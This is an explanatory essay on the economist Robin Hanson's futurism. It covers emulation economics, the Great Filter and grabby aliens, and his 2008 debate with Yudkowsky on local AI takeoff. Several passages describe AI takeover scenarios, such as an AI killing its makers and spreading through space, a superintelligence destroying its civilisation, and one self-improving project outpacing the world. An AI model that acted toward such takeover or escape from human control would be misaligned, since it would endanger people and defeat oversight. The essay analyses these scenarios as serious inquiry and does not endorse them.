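# Robin Hanson on the Great Filter, AI takeoff and the priority of AI catastrophe

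## An economist among the Extropians

Robin Hanson (born 1959) is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia who writes about the far future of technology, especially machine minds. He first studied physics and then, according to his university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, where he worked on artificial intelligence. He later returned to school and finished a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997. He named the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that keeps dead matter from turning into life that visibly spreads through space. People who worry about AI tend to find him puzzling because he expects machine minds to take over nearly all work and transform the world economy, yet has argued since 2008 that preventing an AI catastrophe should not come first. Many people who dismiss the danger do so because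 they doubt such machines will ever arrive.

His early audience was the Extropians, a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s that favoured technology, markets and open-ended human improvement. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome people's biological limits. The philosopher Max More set out the movement's principles, the magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988, and members continued their discussions between issues on a mailing list. They argued about freezing the dead for later revival, building things atom by atom, and moving minds into computers. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, an introduction to the searchable archive, lists Hanson among the participants, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe.

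The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) ranked Hanson "chief among the thinkers" in the magazine *Extropy*, which ran four of his pieces in 1994 and 1995. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* summarises them. One was about war through wormholes, and another imagined copied minds in bodies a few millimetres high. A third came out of an email debate with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and others. Hanson doubted that nanotechnology would arrive as suddenly as Drexler feared, and he disliked the idea of solving politics by building tiny robots to rule everyone. He later said much the same about AI. The fourth piece, on copied brains, is the one people still read.

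In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, the bioethicist James Hughes used Hanson to illustrate an "unreformed extropian anarcho-capitalist perspective". Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and objected, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published their subsequent argument. Hanson granted that he had long kept company with Extropians through mailing lists, conferences and journals. He denied the rest of the description, including any hostility to regulation, and said he was not a libertarian. He had already written on an older personal page, *Robin D. Hanson*, that he had been on the Extropians' mailing list since 1991 but "I don't sign onto any 'ism'". Understandably, Hughes still saw a drift in Hanson's work from democratic deliberation towards markets.

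Hanson has called idea futures, which are betting markets on disputed questions, his best idea. A trader buys a ticket that pays $1 if some claim turns out to be true. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price. Hanson began developing the scheme in 1988 and saw it as a radical alternative to academic institutions, where people without credentials struggle to get a hearing. He takes a similar approach as a futurist. He analyses strange futures with the same economics one would apply to wheat or labour, and asks those who disagree to bet on the outcome.

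### If Uploads Come First

Hanson applied the method to copied minds over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate economics. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), he asked what would follow if engineers learned to copy human brains into computers before they learned to write human-level AI. He called a working software copy of a particular human brain an upload. The later term is emulation, or em.

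The argument starts from a guess that intelligence is very hard to design. If so, computers could match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew what software to run on them. Copying a brain might avoid this problem. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program, so long as she understands the language it was written in. Similarly, engineers could copy a mind without knowing how its parts produce thought, if they had a good model of small brain parts, such as cells and synapses, and a scan showing how one person's parts connect. Once running and given some eyes and fingers, the model should behave as the original person would. Hanson left open whether it would feel anything, since the economics depends only on what the copy can do.

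A copy of a trained lawyer can start work immediately, without the twenty years it takes to raise and train a child, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories made hardware. Hanson considered an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having more copies of herself. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living, and she thinks it would be if its wages covered some minimum. She may agree even if the copy starts life owing money for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. A few people who think this way, a tiny minority but too many to collude, are enough to push wages across the profession down to the lowest that any one of them will accept.

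Suppose 1,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and an emulated lawyer costs $10,000 a year in power, upkeep and loan repayments. Two lawyers, Ann and Beth, allow themselves to be copied. Ann thinks life is worth living on $12,000 a year, while Beth wants $30,000. At first both copy freely, because a new copy earning $100,000 can pay off her loan and live well. Fees fall as the number of copies grows. Beth stops copying when fees reach $30,000, but Ann continues. If clients want 20,000 lawyers once the price has fallen to $12,000, nearly all of them will be copies of Ann. Clients then spend $240 million a year instead of $100 million and get twenty times the work, but the original lawyers have lost their livelihoods.

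If tastes stayed fixed, wages would stop falling at $12,000, and Ann would keep her last $2,000 of comfort. Hanson expected tastes to change, because copying passes on a person's values much faster and far more faithfully than child-rearing does. Lineages content with less would spread, and lenders would seek them out as good risks. The winners would be minds whose habits earned the best long-run return, so they would keep rest that restored their productivity but give up frills. Hanson did not predict that everyone would end up as poor as possible, since a lineage that copied itself just for the pleasure of having more copies would grow for a while and then fall behind richer ones. Attitudes to death would also change, and a copy facing deletion after a failed venture might come to see it as little worse than forgetting a drunken party.

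Wealth can rise while wages fall, which is why Hanson could call this future a dawn. Cheap labour makes land, firms and machines more productive, so their owners gain. An ordinary human gains overall only if she owns enough of them. Suppose her wages fall to zero, capital used to supply a fraction *s* of her income, and the boom multiplies her income from capital by *m*. She comes out ahead only if *s* × *m* is greater than 1. If a tenth of her income came from capital, that part has to grow more than tenfold, and if she owned no capital, she is worse off however large the boom is.

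Hanson saw the problem and claimed that almost everyone *could* be better off. People would have to spread their assets in advance, perhaps by selling fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, and courts would have to enforce loans to emulations. Failing that, he would rather tax emulations and compensate the losers than ban copies. He also opposed delay, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians stalled. A late transition would therefore be more abrupt and give the first few people copied a bigger head start.

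Hanson also addressed the fear that emulations might seize everything. He observed that short people could plot to kill all the tall people tonight, but don't, partly because they can't tell which group would be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, he advised bringing emulations into ordinary work, lending and trade, and warned against treating them as property. A footnote extends the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. This early form of his answer to AI risk relies on the would-be rebels being many and needing the same laws as everybody else.

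*The Age of Em* (2016) expanded the essay into a book-length description of the emulation economy. Its hot, dense cities are filled with minds that typically run about a thousand times faster than a human's, many of them short-lived copies made for a single task. Hanson also added a timetable in which the economy might double every month and the whole era might be over in a year or two of calendar time, which would feel like millennia to its inhabitants.

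The weak point today is the premise that brain emulation would come before AI. Capable AI has arrived, but nobody has emulated a human brain, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes emulation as a field that is still small and somewhat specialised. Some of Hanson's conclusions don't need the premise. The wage argument needs workers that are cheap to copy, and it matters little where the first one came from. Hanson also said in a footnote that his advice to hold diversified assets would be the same if AI came first. But the assurance that the new minds would start out as people, with human motives and a human past, does depend on emulation.

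### Would it be a bad world?

Hughes thought the scenario quite plausible and hated it. He called it a "dismal, elitist utopia" and likened it to Marx's universal misery inside the Matrix. A vast population would live at subsistence, selection would weed out anyone inclined to ask for more, and humans without investments would have nothing to sell. In his debate with Hanson, he proposed the usual remedies of a rich democracy, including a basic income, limits on working hours and, if necessary, limits on copying.

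Hanson first replied that he had made a forecast and was not recommending anything. Economists begin with a lightly regulated model because it is simple, then add policies to see what changes. He also argued that a minimum wage would be hard to enforce. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an emulation and the law sets a minimum wage of $100. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay $1 million a year, or he can secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and none of the copies will report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer in the world that could run an emulation. Hanson guessed that no government could hold wages above about ten times their unregulated level, so if the market wage were $1 a year, the legal one might reach $10. Hughes answered that people already evade labour laws and nobody concludes that the laws should be abolished, and that cheaper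 surveillance would help with enforcement. Both agreed that enforcement would require global governance.

This dispute rested on a disagreement about ethics. Keeping wages high would require preventing most of the copies from existing, which Hanson considered a loss. He thought it was good to create someone whose life is worth living, as his own parents had done. He accepted the implication that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small and happy one. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, but he said it had never seemed repugnant to him. Hughes replied that merely possible people have no rights. He called both the scenario and runaway AI existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

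Hanson has the stronger argument about enforcement, but his ethical case is weaker than he acknowledged. The evidence that the copies' lives are worth living is that the copies would say so, and the process he describes selects minds for saying so. A bigger population also does nothing for a human who owned no shares. Hughes asked him to think of the billions who live on a few dollars a day, who can make little use of advice to buy mutual funds.

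### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

For some years Hanson left the subject alone. Economists showed little interest in his formal models of it, and he was told that continuing would hurt his career. He received tenure in 2005 and later credited it with letting him start blogging in November 2006. At about the same time, he became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research group at Oxford that Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects.

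The blog was *Overcoming Bias*, and its theme was how to believe true things with a mind inclined to overconfidence and wishful thinking. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from its first week, names Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky as its founders, so several old Extropians were involved from the start. The institute sponsored the blog, and Sandberg counts it as part of the institute's outreach, though it carried a disclaimer that Oxford endorsed none of the opinions. Hanson was the gatekeeper, and would-be authors sent their essays to his university address.

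Hanson and Yudkowsky were initially two of five names on the blog, so the common description of them as its co-founders slightly overstates their role. Overcoming Bias' *About* credits a few dozen authors but says most posts came from those two, and LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* calls them the "primary contributors". Yudkowsky later wrote daily posts on human rationality, which he dates in *Overcoming Bias* from August 2007 to May 2009. That period includes his 2008 debate with Hanson over whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world.

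By early 2009 Yudkowsky wanted a more open site, where readers could write posts and vote on what they read. A test version of LessWrong went live at the end of February, and Hanson, one of its first authors, posted on 1 March. Yudkowsky moved his old essays there to give the new site some initial content, and *Overcoming Bias* became Hanson's personal blog.

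## The Great Filter and what it says about catastrophe

In 1996, Hanson began drafting an argument about why nobody has found any sign of aliens. He posted parts of it to the Extropians' mailing list and revised it as members objected. In the final version, *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), he asked how much danger humanity still has ahead of it.

Hanson started by arguing that some life will spread through space if it can. On Earth, species and peoples have kept moving into whatever new territory they could use. This happens even if most of them stay home, because the descendants of a few settlers come to outnumber everyone else. One list member, Michael Wiik, suggested that advanced beings might prefer to explore simulated worlds. Hanson (1996) replied that even they would want more hardware, and that it probably takes only one person in such a society to start an expansion.

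Hanson also argued that anyone looking would notice. Colonists need energy and materials, so they might turn a star's asteroids into solar collectors, which would change its light, or take whole stars apart. But astronomers can explain the planets, stars and galaxies they see with ordinary dead physics. Hanson concluded that the Great Filter must be real and very large. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a visible expansion, without claiming that the list was complete:

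1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multi-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where humanity is now
9. An explosion of colonisation

At least one step must be far less likely than it looks, even though biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step could happen fairly easily and technological optimists have a plausible account of how our descendants reach the stars.

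### The arithmetic

Suppose there are 10²⁰ stars, the round number Hanson used on the mailing list, and let *p* be the chance that any one of them produces a visible expansion. If *p* were 10⁻¹⁹, we would expect about ten expansions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. So *p* is probably not much more than 10⁻²⁰.

This tiny number is the chance of getting as far as humanity has, multiplied by the chance of going on from here to expand visibly. Suppose the chance of passing all the past steps is 10⁻¹². About 100 million planets would then have reached our stage without any of them going on to expand visibly, so our own chance of doing so would be at most about 10⁻⁸. If the chance of passing the past steps is 10⁻²⁰, we are probably the only ones to have got this far, and we can infer nothing about our future from the silence.

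Finding life elsewhere would therefore be bad news. When Hanson was writing, researchers had just reported possible traces of ancient life in a Martian meteorite. If life began independently on two planets around the same star, it must begin easily, unless the two shared some unusual environment. Someone who had attributed a factor of 10⁻¹² to the origin of life would then have to conclude that either the later steps in evolution are a trillion times harder than she thought, or much of the filter lies ahead. A radio signal from aliens would be worse, since it would show that every step up to radio is easier than it looked. The evidence from Mars would be less worrying if rocks had carried life between the planets, because life would then have needed to start only once.

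A filter in our future need not kill anyone. Travel between stars may be impossible, or a world government might permanently ban colonisation. Hanson counted both as ways of failing to expand, though someone who has no wish to fill the universe might be content with either. He dismissed the idea that advanced civilisations grow peaceful and stay at home, because even if 99% of them did, that would reduce the number that expand by a factor of only 100.

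### Why fossils can't show which step was hard

Life on Earth got through each of its past steps within about two billion years. It seems odd to call any of them astronomically unlikely. Hanson's answer built on work by the physicist Brandon Carter, and he illustrated it with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. Each lock has one more dial than the last, so it takes ten times as long on average. The burglar almost always fails. Hanson worked out how long each lock takes in the rare hours when all five open:

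| Dials on the lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time in a successful hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

The last lock is ten times harder than the fourth, yet when the burglar succeeds, both take about a quarter of an hour. A lock that usually takes 100 hours has the same tiny chance of opening in every minute. Making it harder means the burglar succeeds less often, but hardly changes when the lock opens if he does succeed. In general, if *n* hard steps have to fit into a window of length *W* and they all succeed, each takes about *W*/(*n* + 1) on average, and about the same amount of time is left over at the end. The chance of completing them all is proportional to *W*ⁿ.

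We could only exist on a planet where every past step succeeded. On such a planet, complex cells would have appeared at roughly the same time whether they usually take 30 billion years or 30 trillion to evolve, so we can't tell from the fossil record which step was the filter.

It may be possible to estimate roughly how many hard steps there are. Hanson's draft of August 1996 had seven steps, each cutting the odds by a factor of a thousand. By 1998 he had about nine hard biological steps, plus getting the right planet and surviving the present. If those eleven steps each cut the odds by an average factor of 100, together they cut them by a factor of 10²², which is enough to explain why we see no alien civilisations. Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in biology, the part he believed people understand least. Even so, if surviving the present is an average step, humanity has only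 about a 1% chance of avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonisation.

### "Obsessively focused"

In September 1996, a list member called Hara Ra suggested that the filter might lie ahead. He worried about AIs that were not benevolent and about grey goo, tiny machines that turn everything around them into copies of themselves. Hanson (1996) answered that humanity would then have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of ever starting a wave of colonisation, and that Extropians should become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios". He pointed them to a list of dangers by the philosopher John Leslie and did not single out AI.

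That figure assumes the whole filter is in the future, but even a small part of it would be alarming. In *Beware future filters* (2010), Hanson supposed that only a tenth of the filter remains, measured in factors of ten. If the whole filter is 10²⁰, two of its twenty factors of ten remain, and our chance of expanding is about 1%.

The Great Filter is Hanson's strongest argument for putting catastrophe first. He gave little weight to most estimates of particular disasters, which he thought rested on vague intuitions. He treated the lack of any sign of alien civilizations differently, because it could show that some danger was worse than it looked even before anyone knew which one. In the 1998 essay, he was even willing to sacrifice substantial economic growth to protect ecosystems.

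Hanson became more worried in 2010 because of an argument by Katja Grace, then a student in Australia. In *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead*, she used the self-indication assumption, which favours possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in your position they contain. Suppose there are three planets and one filter. If the filter comes before life or before intelligence, one planet reaches our stage. If it comes just before space colonisation, all three do. If these three cases start out equally likely, the assumption gives the late filter a probability of three in five. With a realistic number of planets, a late filter becomes overwhelmingly likely.

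Hanson accepted this, and wrote in *Very Bad News* (2010) that he would "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk. The assumption is contentious because it favours any theory that implies more observers, even if little else supports it. In November, Hanson still thought that almost all of the filter was most likely in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, but he wasn't willing to bet humanity's future on that.

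### Could AI be the filter?

An AI that killed its makers would survive them and could gather resources and spread through space. From a distance it would look just like an expanding civilisation, and nobody has seen one. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson credited this point to Grace. If such AIs were common, he wrote, "we'd see the paperclips out there", referring to the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. His remaining candidates for a future filter were engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden climate change, slow-spreading grey goo, hostile aliens and a totalitarian government that ends growth. He recommended building refuges, which work better against a virus than against an intelligent enemy.

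Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, concluded that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should think AI is the main danger, and that if you are confident AI is the main danger, you should think the filter is mostly behind us. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post said that people at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had always believed this.

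The silence of the sky isn't evidence for a catastrophe in which AI expands through space, but it doesn't show that AI is safe either. Lewis gave the example of a planet with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, whose inhabitants then have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving AI. If they did arise, they would see a silent sky and AI would still probably kill them.

The astronomer Michael Garrett takes the opposite view in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He proposed that civilisations develop superintelligent AI long before they can live on several planets, and that it destroys them within 100 to 200 years of their becoming detectable. He applied this to the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilisations broadcasting at any one time. With optimistic values for the other terms, the number in our galaxy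 is about 0.01 × *L*, where *L* is how many years each one lasts. If *L* is 100 to 200 years, the galaxy has only one or two broadcasting civilisations at a time.

This would explain why radio searches fail, but it doesn't explain why nobody sees an expansion. Garrett's formula implies one new civilisation every century, or about 100 million over ten billion years if the rate held steady. If even one of them had left behind machines that spread across the galaxy, we should probably see the results. Garrett says machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space. He suggests a nuclear war started by AI could destroy both the machines and their makers, but he also describes a superintelligence killing its makers with a virus, which would leave the machines unharmed. For his theory to work, the machines would have to fail almost every time too.

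The machines may spread without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) develops this possibility and recommends searching for alien artefacts, since machine industry might give off little that a telescope could detect. This challenges Hanson's claim that anyone looking would notice an expansion. If quiet machines are common, the silence doesn't show that civilisations fail to expand, so it gives no reason to think that AI or anything else stops them.

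### Does the silence need explaining?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the silence looks puzzling only because people multiply single best guesses together. In their simple example, nine factors determine the chance of intelligent life around a star, and each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

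They then used ranges meant to reflect what scientists know. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain factor, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Before considering the silence, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The silence raised the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on how they modelled the evidence.

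Most of that change was in the estimate for the origin of life, because people know so little about it. The median estimate of how long civilisations last fell by a factor of two at most, so the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. Hanson had also guessed that the filter was mostly biological, but this result makes his argument much less alarming.

The result depends on which quantities one treats as highly uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that between 1% and 100% of intelligent species become detectable, which largely rules out a severe filter at that stage. They acknowledged that the conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain. Someone who thinks we know almost nothing about how technological civilisations turn out could reasonably consider the fraction that uncertain.

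### Grabby aliens

Hanson returned to the question in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), this time asking why humans have appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer. If advanced life needs six hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies its chance by 2⁶, or 64. Most advanced life should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the far future. A sceptic can avoid much of the puzzle by assuming that planets around small, long-lived stars are not habitable. With six hard steps and a limit of ten billion years on habitability, humans may be only about 10% early, which isn't very surprising.

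Their explanation is that "grabby" civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a species like ours has to appear before they arrive. They called a civilisation grabby if it expands quickly, lasts, visibly changes the space it controls and keeps others from arising there. The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear and the speed at which they spread. Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of steps from Earth's history and the rate by treating the date of humanity's appearance as typical. Because we see no grabby civilisations, they inferred that the speed is more than half that of light, since slower expansions would usually be visible long before they arrived. We would therefore get little warning, a point the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in a blog post titled *Once we can see them, it's too late*.

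They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Anyone who sees an empty sky must be in a region that no one has yet reached, so our sky isn't the fair sample of 10²⁰ stars that Hanson had originally taken it to be. With the paper's average of 100 million stars per galaxy, there is one grabby civilisation for every 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ stars. The filter is still enormous, but much smaller than 10²⁰. Since the model doesn't depend on who does the expanding, some of the grabby civilisations could be AIs that killed their makers.

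The size of the filter ahead depends on how many ordinary civilisations there are for each one that becomes grabby, a ratio that Hanson and colleagues call *R*. If humanity is typical, its chance of becoming grabby is 1/*R*. One of them ran a Twitter poll in which the median answer implied a 40% chance, or an *R* of about 2.5. *R* would have to be above 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, and above ten million for us to expect one active there now, even if such civilisations last a million years.

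A signal from a neighbour would therefore suggest that almost no civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. Hanson (2021) made this point in the title of a blog post, *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*. But we should expect a silent galaxy whether *R* is 2 or 1,000, so we can't tell from the silence alone whether humanity has a good chance or a very poor one.

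## Will one AI project outrun the world? The 2008 debate with Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias* about how quickly machine intelligence will change life on Earth and who will control it, questions that can't be answered from the lack of any sign of aliens. Hanson looked for the answers in economic history, and Yudkowsky thought he was looking in the wrong place. Yudkowsky's institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

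Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented change and risk, that it would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should work on making it friendly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

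Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", in a passage that opens *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a later LessWrong review of the debate. He meant an increase over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would become far smarter than anything else around, and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. People call this scenario "foom" or "local takeoff".

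"Gradual" AI progress could mean that the world will change slowly, or that no project will get far ahead of the others. The second can be true without the first, since the whole economy might double every month while each firm stays close to its rivals. Hanson expected the world to change extremely fast, but he didn't expect one project to get far ahead of the rest.

### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that three long periods of steady growth, or growth modes, described the estimates well. For the time before humans, he used the size of the largest animal brains as a rough substitute for output. His preferred model gave these figures:

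| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. Hanson explained this by saying that the change from farming to industry wasn't finished and growth was still climbing towards its new rate. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year. The world economy hasn't come close to that since, so 15 years is a safer starting point.

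If the next mode speeds up growth as much as farming did, by a factor of 250, a doubling time of 15 years would fall to about three weeks. If the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, it sped up growth only about 60 times over farming, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of three months. Hanson started from a doubling time of 6.3 years and got between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In one of his illustrations, the new mode begins to show in growth figures in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

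This arithmetic doesn't show what would cause such a change. Hanson thought the best candidate was machines that replace human labour, and he expected emulations to be the first of them. He thought progress in hand-coded AI was slow, and most older researchers in the field thought success was many decades away. Trend projections suggested that emulation would take two to six decades.

Three modes are a tiny sample. The forecast depends on two ratios, or three if animal brains count, and the oldest population figures are rough inferences from genetics. The method is even less reliable about dates. When Hanson assumed that industry would last for as much growth as an earlier mode had, he got 1976, 1996 or 2072 for the next transition, and two of those years had already passed. He also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that output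 would grow 22-fold by 2000, while a simpler model predicted 35-fold, closer to the actual 37-fold.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced the recent trends, so he saw no reason to extend them past the point where something else does the engineering. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. He thought a self-improving AI should be much faster than one doubling a month, and that it made no sense to predict a month for both. Hanson answered that his estimate didn't assume any particular invention. He also put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half, which is a lot of doubt about a forecast he relied on so heavily.

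Even a correct doubling time doesn't show who will get ahead, but Hanson used the same history to address that question too. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly among competitors. He thought this was mainly because information had become easier to copy.

### Does self-improvement feed on itself?

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the idea that an AI that could rewrite its own program would be both the designer and the product. Earlier designers hardly changed while their products improved. Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't redesign it. Human brains produced science and computers, but today's scientists have much the same brains as the first farmers.

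He compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes at a constant speed *v* covers a distance *vt* in time *t*. If the wheelbarrow's speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already gone, the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected an AI below some threshold of ability to get almost nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, and an AI above the threshold to take off.

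One objection is that each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors and hadn't needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. This is weak evidence, because evolution and a team of engineers may run out of easy improvements at very different rates.

Hanson accepted that improvements can lead to further improvements. People have always used tools to make better tools, and sometimes a group of tools improves together very quickly. But he thought these bursts usually run out, and that at most three had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy. He also pointed out that an AI could have full access to its own design without knowing which changes would help.

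Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the designer matter most, growth should have sped up far more with the arrival of human culture than with farming or industry, but it didn't. The theory also seemed to imply that writing caused the farming speed-up, though few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Yudkowsky said Hanson was reading too much into the theory. He was interested in how quickly designs improve, which may not show up in the amount of grain or the number of people, and he hadn't been thinking about farming at all. That reply is fair, but it makes his theory hard to disprove with historical evidence.

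### Douglas Engelbart's team

Hanson's favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968, the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to an audience of a thousand professionals. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that planned to improve its tools this way in secret until it could take over most industries. Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone Hanson knew of, and had understood the most powerful invention of his century years before almost everyone else.

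Yet Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over anything. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart. Useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought Engelbart failed because what his team produced did too little to increase its ability to produce more. A computer mouse, for example, makes an engineer's work easier without changing her brain.

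Hanson's example shows that a clever team with a head start and good tools can still fail. But Engelbart's tools never did the engineers' thinking for them, so the example can't show what happens when tools do. The comparison is more useful now that AI systems do some of the research that produces their successors.

### A few big insights or a lot of small ones

Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, using firms that make lawnmowers or mobile phones as his example. One was how "lumpy" the design is. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, one firm can get them right and win by a wide margin, but if it depends on many small choices, no single firm is likely to get nearly all of them right while everyone else gets them wrong. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added another factor, the speed at which a competitor's output goes back into improving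 the competitor.

They disagreed about how lumpy AI would be, meaning how much it would depend on a few large insights. Hanson thought most insights are small and the large ones are too rare to plan on. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the overall design of a mind, and that a few deep insights would be enough to get that design right. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996.

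In June 2011 they debated again, in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and got closer to their central disagreement. Yudkowsky said that about ten insights might separate existing AI from superhuman AI, or perhaps only one or two important ones. He thought humans had overtaken animals that had been around for millions of years longer because humans had better brains. Hanson put more weight on what people had learned since. He argued that if someone gave a group of humans better brains and left them alone in a forest, the rest of us would still beat them because we have so much more accumulated knowledge and technique.

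Both explanations of human success may be right, because people needed an unusual brain to start accumulating knowledge. Local takeoff depends on how quickly a new mind could learn what humans already know, and whether its rivals could learn it just as fast.

### Would the gains stay with one team?

Local takeoff also requires that other projects can't keep up by copying. Yudkowsky had been to conferences on general AI where everyone seemed to have a different architecture, and he couldn't imagine those systems trading what they knew. Even two AIs built the same way might each form their own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it, until their thoughts were effectively in different languages. An improvement to one program would be hard to sell to the owner of another, so its benefits would build up in one place.

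Hanson thought this variety was typical of a young technology. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes before most people settled on what worked. He expected that as AI designs became more alike, teams would find it easier to copy and trade improvements. They would also need one another's products, so part of a winner's gains would go to its suppliers.

### Who predicted better?

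The LessWrong reviewer searched the book for predictions that later events could settle, and asked whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's readers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. Cyc, in the first row, is a project whose staff enter facts about the world by hand.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
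| Which comes first, AI or emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a little | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's advances help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |

The reviewer thought Hanson did a little better overall, though a reader who gives Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. Computing power seemed especially important, because the advances that began in 2012 came from running fairly old methods on far more hardware. That would have surprised anyone who expected a breakthrough on a desktop computer.

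Some of the verdicts are doubtful. One commenter objected that two language models still can't pass concepts directly to each other, and that companies mostly train each new system from scratch. Yudkowsky was therefore closer to the truth about AI systems exchanging concepts. But a rival doesn't need to extract concepts from a model if its engineers can copy the method that produced it, and nearly every major project came to use the same basic design, the transformer. Hanson's answer therefore matters more for local takeoff.

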